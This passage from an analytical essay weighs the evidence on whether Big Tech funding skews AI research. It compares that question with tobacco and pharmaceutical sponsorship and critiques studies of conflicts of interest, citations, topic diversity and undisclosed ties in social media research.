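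In the same table, the share among AI professors generally is also 58%, compared with 29 of 66, or 44%, among computer scientists outside AI. So companies appear to favor AI professors, but not particularly those who study AI's harms. The brothers included the AI group because they saw this possibility. The distinction matters for the analogy because a technology company can have ordinary reasons to fund an AI laboratory, such as wanting its results or its graduates, while it's harder to think of an ordinary reason for a cigarette company to fund research on pet birds.

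An even more striking figure is that 97% of ethics faculty have had financial ties to Big Tech. This counts anyone who ever had a grant, a graduate fellowship or a job there, including consulting and internships. It describes 32 of 33 professors with known histories, or 65% of all 49. By the same test, 88% of AI faculty (75 of 85) and 84% of all computer science faculty (125 of 148) had ties. If three more of the 33 ethics professors had had none, they would have matched the AI faculty. (The breakdown by university for AI faculty contains an apparent copying error, since its Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat those for ethics faculty, but the total of 135 agrees with the rest of the paper.)

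The paper discloses that Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google and received some of his funding from the Vector Institute. A professor with that history would be among the 97%. Because the measure would count one of the sharper critics of the industry as financially tied to it, we can't learn much from the 97% figure about how such ties affect a person's views. The brothers say they don't mean to question anyone's integrity and that four elite universities can't represent all of academia.

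They also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentaries published after 2015 on the social effects of AI. Of the 17 they found, ten had at least one author with a past or present tie to the companies. All these figures suggest that conflicts of interest were common at the top of the field, but they don't measure how the money affected the research.

### Testing the analogy

The most important difference is in the evidence of intent. Abdalla and Abdalla write that they can see the tobacco companies' intentions only because litigation exposed them, and that they cannot prove that technology companies mean to influence academia. They also softened their abstract, which said in the first version (2020) that Big Tech "is actively distorting" academia and in the final version that it "can" do so. They argue that perverse incentives warp research regardless of intent, because a professor who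 needs a grant will propose what the funder is likely to accept.

They add that Google seems to agree that funding can influence research. In 2017 the company questioned a critical report on its funding of academics because a rival, Oracle, had paid the group behind the report. The point is fair, but it doesn't show how large the effect of funding is.

They also chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction" in readers, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research and thought peer review was enough protection. The brothers reply that medicine has peer review too, and nobody there considers it enough protection against tobacco money. This reply is convincing, and would be just as convincing without the disgust. Tobacco funding disgusts people largely because cigarettes kill and the companies knew it, and neither reason applies to a Google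 grant.

The harms of AI are less settled than those of smoking. The brothers accept that most people think the technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to point to a dead smoker than to show that a recommendation algorithm damages democracy. The tobacco companies hid a definite finding. A company that funds mathematical work on fairness, but not work on whether the police should have face recognition at all, may be steering the field, but it isn't denying anything it knows to be true. David Harris, who managed research for Meta's responsible AI team, told ITPro Today that corporate laboratories might not censor results but might influence which projects people take on.

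The tobacco council also influenced the research agenda when it paid for basic cancer research, so the history does include a precedent for that. But the council is notorious for manufacturing doubt, and the brothers have no equivalent case from technology. Their nearest example is Facebook, which concealed information but did not pay scientists to create doubt. Leaked emails indicated that the company knew that others, including Cambridge Analytica, were breaking its rules on collecting users' data, and Mark Zuckerberg left this out of his opening statement to Congress.

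AI researchers depend on industry for access in a way that tobacco researchers did not. An epidemiologist could study smokers without asking a cigarette company, but the brothers note that critical work on commercial AI is nearly impossible unless companies open systems they protect as trade secrets. Public health could therefore cut its ties to industry more easily than AI research can. The brothers would still require people who study AI's effects on society to be financially independent of industry, perhaps in a field separate from computer science, while letting industry pay for technical work. They also want every researcher to post complete funding information online. An ethics researcher without industry funding would still need access to the systems, so the brothers also call for laws that force companies to provide it.

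Some researchers welcomed the paper, but another conference rejected it as "conspiratorial". Abdalla told Williams that the reaction had been very divisive, but that the Google revelations of late 2020 had turned a theoretical paper into a practical one. He thought many academics shared his concern but feared that whoever gave up the money first would suffer most. He proposed a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities, but had little hope that anyone would create it. The computer scientist Rediet Abebe, however, said in 2020 that she would refuse Google's money. VentureBeat reported her argument that one person might keep funding and research apart, but if many people take money from one source, the community as a whole will shift toward work that serves that source. This argument is easier to defend than a charge of deliberate manipulation because it doesn't require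 professors to be dishonest or anyone to have a secret plan.

### Calls for more evidence

Newer versions of the comparison are about policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation, as they were for tobacco and fossil fuels. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations: a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. The quotations sound alike, but the doctor was wrong because good evidence already existed, including the Surgeon General's report of the year before. The same demand could be reasonable for a risk that nobody has yet observed.

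Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that the evidence on AI is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure, so policymakers who wait for proof may never get the information they need. They therefore distinguish rules on what developers may do with their systems from rules on process, such as requirements to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Although thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, it is a reason to adopt reporting rules now, because these produce evidence. Casper and colleagues answer the objection that such rules would lead to heavier ones by saying that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

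One of their targets is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors. Five of the 17, including a Meta vice president and cofounders of several AI companies, had industry affiliations that the article should have disclosed but did not. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name those affiliations. Still, the two sides are closer than the tobacco parallel implies. Bommasani and his coauthors asked for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, but they too called for a registry and incident reporting. Casper and his coauthors thank Bommasani in their acknowledgements and warn readers not to treat everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp.

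*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, using the tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical industries as models. It reports 249 instances in 100 news stories. Only a few of the 27, such as funding research and promoting unscientific studies, have much to do with research. Some of the most common, such as disregarding existing law, are not capture in the sense of a public institution coming to serve an industry, because a company can break a law that regulators are trying to enforce.

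The count also depends heavily on which stories the team read. Researchers had collected 25 in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around major AI policy events. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum stories and 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people read each story. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 stories and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and the count of 249 should not serve as such a measure.

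### Could lawsuits produce the documents?

The question of intent will stay open without internal documents, but lawsuits may now produce some. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), a Tech Policy Press report. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. As in the tobacco litigation, one issue is what the company knew about its product. If the cases reach discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the states could obtain internal safety tests and reports of harm. They would have less reason to ask about grants to professors, unless OpenAI relied on outside research to defend its claims.

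The public might not see the documents even then. The tobacco files became a public archive because the states made publication a condition of settling, and the attorneys general would probably have to insist on the same from OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which CBS News reported in October 2026, are less likely to make documents public. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, but normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case.

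Technology companies may also have left less written evidence than tobacco companies did. They have had decades to learn from the tobacco files, and Casper and his coauthors quote standard legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may read those documents to a jury. But Google's staff wrote down both the instruction about a positive tone and the plan for academic allies, and both became public through leaks, as the Brown & Williamson papers did.

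## Does industry money change what researchers study or conclude?

Leaked files can show what a company hoped to get for its money. To find out whether it succeeded, researchers have to compare the findings of many studies of the same question, some with industry ties and some without. Medical researchers have done this since the 1990s.

### How medicine tests for bias

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors, who didn't know the study's hypotheses or who had written the articles, rated each article's quality. They and one of the researchers classified its conclusion. The researchers also checked whether the authors had taken tobacco industry money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities. Of the 39 reviews that concluded passive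 smoking was harmless, 29 had authors with such ties.

Barnes and Bero then controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, and only a tie to the tobacco industry predicted a finding of no harm. The odds of that finding were about 88 times as high for authors with a tie. The estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 16 to 477), but even the low end is a very large effect. The industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, so the result doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. Either way, a doctor who read the reviews would have got a distorted picture of the danger.

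Drug trials allow a broader test. Most declare their funding, and trials in one area of medicine are often similar enough to pool, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from the international medical evidence network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. In the combined results, studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

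The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks miss whatever causes the difference. The bias may enter before the trial starts. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor, or fund only trials it expects to win, and each trial will still pass the checks. If so, influence over the choice of questions can produce outcome bias without anyone falsifying a result.

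The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The comparison leaves out trials with no industry funding, so it can't show the full effect.

There appears to be no equivalent test for AI. Bosten and Kleinberg suggested comparing what researchers publish before and after they join a company. This would reduce selection bias, because it compares researchers' work with their own earlier work.

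The effect of funding on conclusions is hard to test in AI, partly because few papers address the same question. A test like the one on passive smoking would need dozens of papers on, say, whether a company's face recognition works equally well for everyone. But a typical AI paper presents a new method and reports that it beats older ones, whoever paid for the work.

AI researchers have kept poor records of their funding, which makes it harder to test whether industry money influences their work. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Only three papers contained a conflict-of-interest statement, although 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the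 three conferences, began to require disclosure of financial conflicts, which should make it easier to test for influence in later papers.

### Funding and citations

The most detailed study of who funds AI papers examines citations, not conclusions. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) sorted 49,811 papers from ten top conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders named in their acknowledgements. It counted 4,801 as industry-funded, 25,190 as having other funding and 19,820 as having none. Industry's share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Despite the title, industry included any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit, not just the largest technology companies.

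The 11% is far below the 38% of conference papers that had an industry author in the same year. The two studies covered different conferences (NeurIPS is not among the ten), and the 11% counts acknowledged funding rather than authorship. Researchers on a company's payroll have no particular reason to thank it as a funder. If Google employees write a paper on salary and acknowledge no grant, it counts as unfunded, so unfunded papers are not necessarily independent of industry.

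To measure attention, Gnewuch and Ruas introduced the Citation Preference Ratio. It divides the citations that a group of papers receives by the number it would receive if citations simply followed the number of papers:

Citation Preference Ratio = citations received ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)

Suppose a field has 100 papers that together receive 1,000 citations, and industry funded ten of the papers. Those ten would be expected to receive 100 citations. If they receive 150, their ratio is 1.5.

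The ratio for industry-funded papers had passed 1 by 2021, so AI researchers were citing them more than their numbers would predict. But the ratio for unfunded papers was even higher until 2022. This is odd, because unfunded papers had the fewest citations on the study's simpler measure, with a median of 10, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 86 for industry-funded papers. Perhaps the ratio includes older classics for which the database records no funder.

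The medians are the study's best evidence. They show a large gap, but the comparison doesn't adjust for subject, team size or year of publication. Several of the study's other claims are weaker than they appear.

One reported finding is that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages come from dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. The industry-funded group had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of its 4,801 papers had at least 570 citations each, which gives about 12%. This method favors industry, which has the smallest group, because the h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers. For example, four papers with 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations have an h-index of 2, or 50% of the group. Adding four more papers with the same citations raises the h-index only to 3, or 38%, though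 the papers are no worse. The citation threshold also differs between groups. A paper with other funding needed 893 citations to count as high impact, while an industry-funded one needed 570.

The study also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and says that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is about 1.8%. (The test that they name, Levene's, compares how spread out groups are and doesn't produce a correlation at all.)

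The claim of "greater insularity" in the full title has a similar problem. The share of citations that industry-funded papers gave to other industry-funded papers was two percentage points above the average across the three groups, but both other groups favored their own kind by more. Comparisons in percentage points tend to make large groups look more insular, so industry-funded papers might still be the most insular in proportion to their number, but the study doesn't show this. As for the "larger recency bias", the work that industry-funded papers cited was 4.8 years old on average, only about three months newer than the average for unfunded papers.

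Even a large citation gap would not show bias, because some industry-funded papers introduce tools, such as PyTorch, that other researchers then cite. Companies also hire successful academics, who bring their reputations with them. Hagendorff and Meding also found that industry papers received more citations, but said they could not separate the effect of working in industry from the effect of hiring strong researchers.

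### Which questions get studied

There is more evidence on agenda influence, though much of it is old. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020, revised 2022) used a statistical model to find the topics in AI papers posted to a large preprint website up to August 2020, then measured how diverse the topics were in several ways. One measure takes each pair of topics and multiplies their shares of the research by the distance between them, so diversity is higher when research spreads evenly over topics that have little in common. For example, two topics one unit apart score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if each has half the research, but only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if one has 90% and the other 10%.

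On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) spread to new problems, then leveled off from 2017. Some of the checks showed a decline, but the evidence as a whole favors a plateau.

Papers with a company author were less diverse in topic than the rest on every measure. They more often covered online recommendations, advertising and the chips that run deep learning, while academics did more work on health, ethics and law. One would expect roughly this of companies that sell advertising and cloud computing, and it would matter less if academics covered the topics companies neglect.

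The difference was harder to find when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organizations and adjusted for how much each one published. The estimated effect of being a company was more than twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance, in only five of their 18 versions of the analysis. Their table nevertheless marks every estimate as statistically significant, even one that is a small fraction of its standard error. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the organizations with the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft, though these rankings are very uncertain.

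Those four universities also often work with companies, which may have drawn them toward the same topics. But leading departments and companies could also have converged because deep learning was working. Klinger and colleagues describe a "hardware lottery" in which chips designed for video games happened to suit neural networks, whose main ideas were decades old, and money followed the early successes. AlexNet, which a university team trained on gaming cards, fits that account well. Governments may add to the pressure toward the same topics because they too want quick economic returns and fear losing a race with other countries, so public funding doesn't necessarily make research more diverse.

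Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and don't claim that companies caused the plateau. But they found that papers with a company author received about 2.5 times as many citations as others after adjusting for year and team size, and still about 2.1 times as many after a detailed adjustment for topic. Popular topics explain only a small part of the gap. If other researchers follow the papers they cite, companies could steer the field while writing a minority of its papers.

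Hagendorff and Meding found that industry papers took up adversarial methods and reinforcement learning about two years before academic papers did. Companies may have set the trend, or they may just have spotted it sooner.

Gnewuch and Ruas, using somewhat newer data, also conclude that industry-funded work is narrower. Ten fields received 77% of the citations in industry-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded papers. The gaps are small, and the comparison seems to use the ten fields that industry-funded papers cite most, which would almost guarantee that those papers had the highest share.

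### Research on AI's harms

Whittaker was mainly concerned with work that might embarrass the companies. Hagendorff and Meding expected academics to address such topics more often than industry researchers, but found almost no difference. They searched for words such as "fairness", "privacy", "security" and "ethic", and the shares of industry and academic papers that used at least one differed by 3.1 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. But the search covered the whole text, including the reference list, so a paper on faster image recognition could count because it cited one article on privacy.

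A better approach is to count papers about these subjects. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) does this for companies that hold AI patents. Nur Ahmed, who also led the *Science* article, wrote it with other coauthors. "Responsible AI" here means research on the ethical, social and legal sides of the technology. Of the 519 companies that had published AI research between 2010 and 2022, only 34.5% had published any on responsible AI.

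That figure includes many companies that published little research of any kind, so the comparison of the 100 leading companies with 100 leading universities is more useful. The companies devoted a smaller part of their AI research to responsible AI, covered fewer topics, and raised moral and environmental questions less often. Their output was lower whether the researchers identified responsible AI papers with a trained classifier, keywords suggested by experts, or a large language model.

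This doesn't contradict Hagendorff and Meding, since a company's engineers can mention privacy as often as academics do while fewer of them make it their subject. It also doesn't show that companies suppress such work. IBM, Google and Microsoft published responsible-AI papers at rates similar to those of elite universities, and half of the 50 most-cited papers at three leading conferences on the subject had an industry author. A critic could take that count as good news about the companies or as a sign that they influence their own critics, and it doesn't show which reading is correct.

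The data also stop in 2022 and cover only peer-reviewed work, so they leave out safety research that companies post on their own websites. That omission matters more now than it did in 2022.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The most recent evidence comes from social media research, a neighboring field where researchers depend on companies for data in much the same way. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their staff within each journal's disclosure period (three to five years).

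They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers revealed one to readers. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. About a third of the academic editors who judged the papers also had a tie, and the published papers disclosed none of the editors' ties.

The most common tie was past collaboration, which is weaker than a grant or a salary. A scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher would count as having a tie even if the new paper was about Facebook. But the search also missed many ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Outsiders can't easily check the count because Bak-Coleman and colleagues have not released their data, which would identify individuals. Their own disclosures are unusually full and include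 Microsoft funding for a center that two of them belong to.

The ties were more common than average in research on why people share misinformation, much of it experiments with false headlines, and less common in research on how the platforms themselves work. This is what one would expect if companies preferred studies that look for the problem in users' behavior rather than in product design. However, research on mental health, perhaps the most damaging subject for the companies, had about the average share of ties.

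Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the companies changed what scientists wanted to study or chose scientists who already wanted to study it. Selection seems likely to be a large part of the answer, since the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of industry support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

Companies' choices about whom to fund can skew a literature even when every scientist is honest. Suppose ten researchers each write one paper a year. Five study platform design and tend to find harm, and five study users and tend not to. If a company's grants let the second group write two papers a year each, the first group's share of the papers falls from a half to a third. No researcher has changed a conclusion, so comparing each one's work before and after the grant would not reveal the influence. Detecting it would require comparing the researchers whom companies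 support with those they pass over.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether papers with industry ties reached conclusions that suited the companies. Even a good test of that kind would miss papers that were never released. In 2020, Google's reviewers altered drafts before outsiders could read them, and a company that drops a draft entirely leaves less evidence. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies are also turning away from peer-reviewed conferences, citing the reports on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4, which the companies released themselves. In medicine, researchers record many trials in public registers before the trials begin, so others can notice when results are missing, but AI research has no general equivalent.
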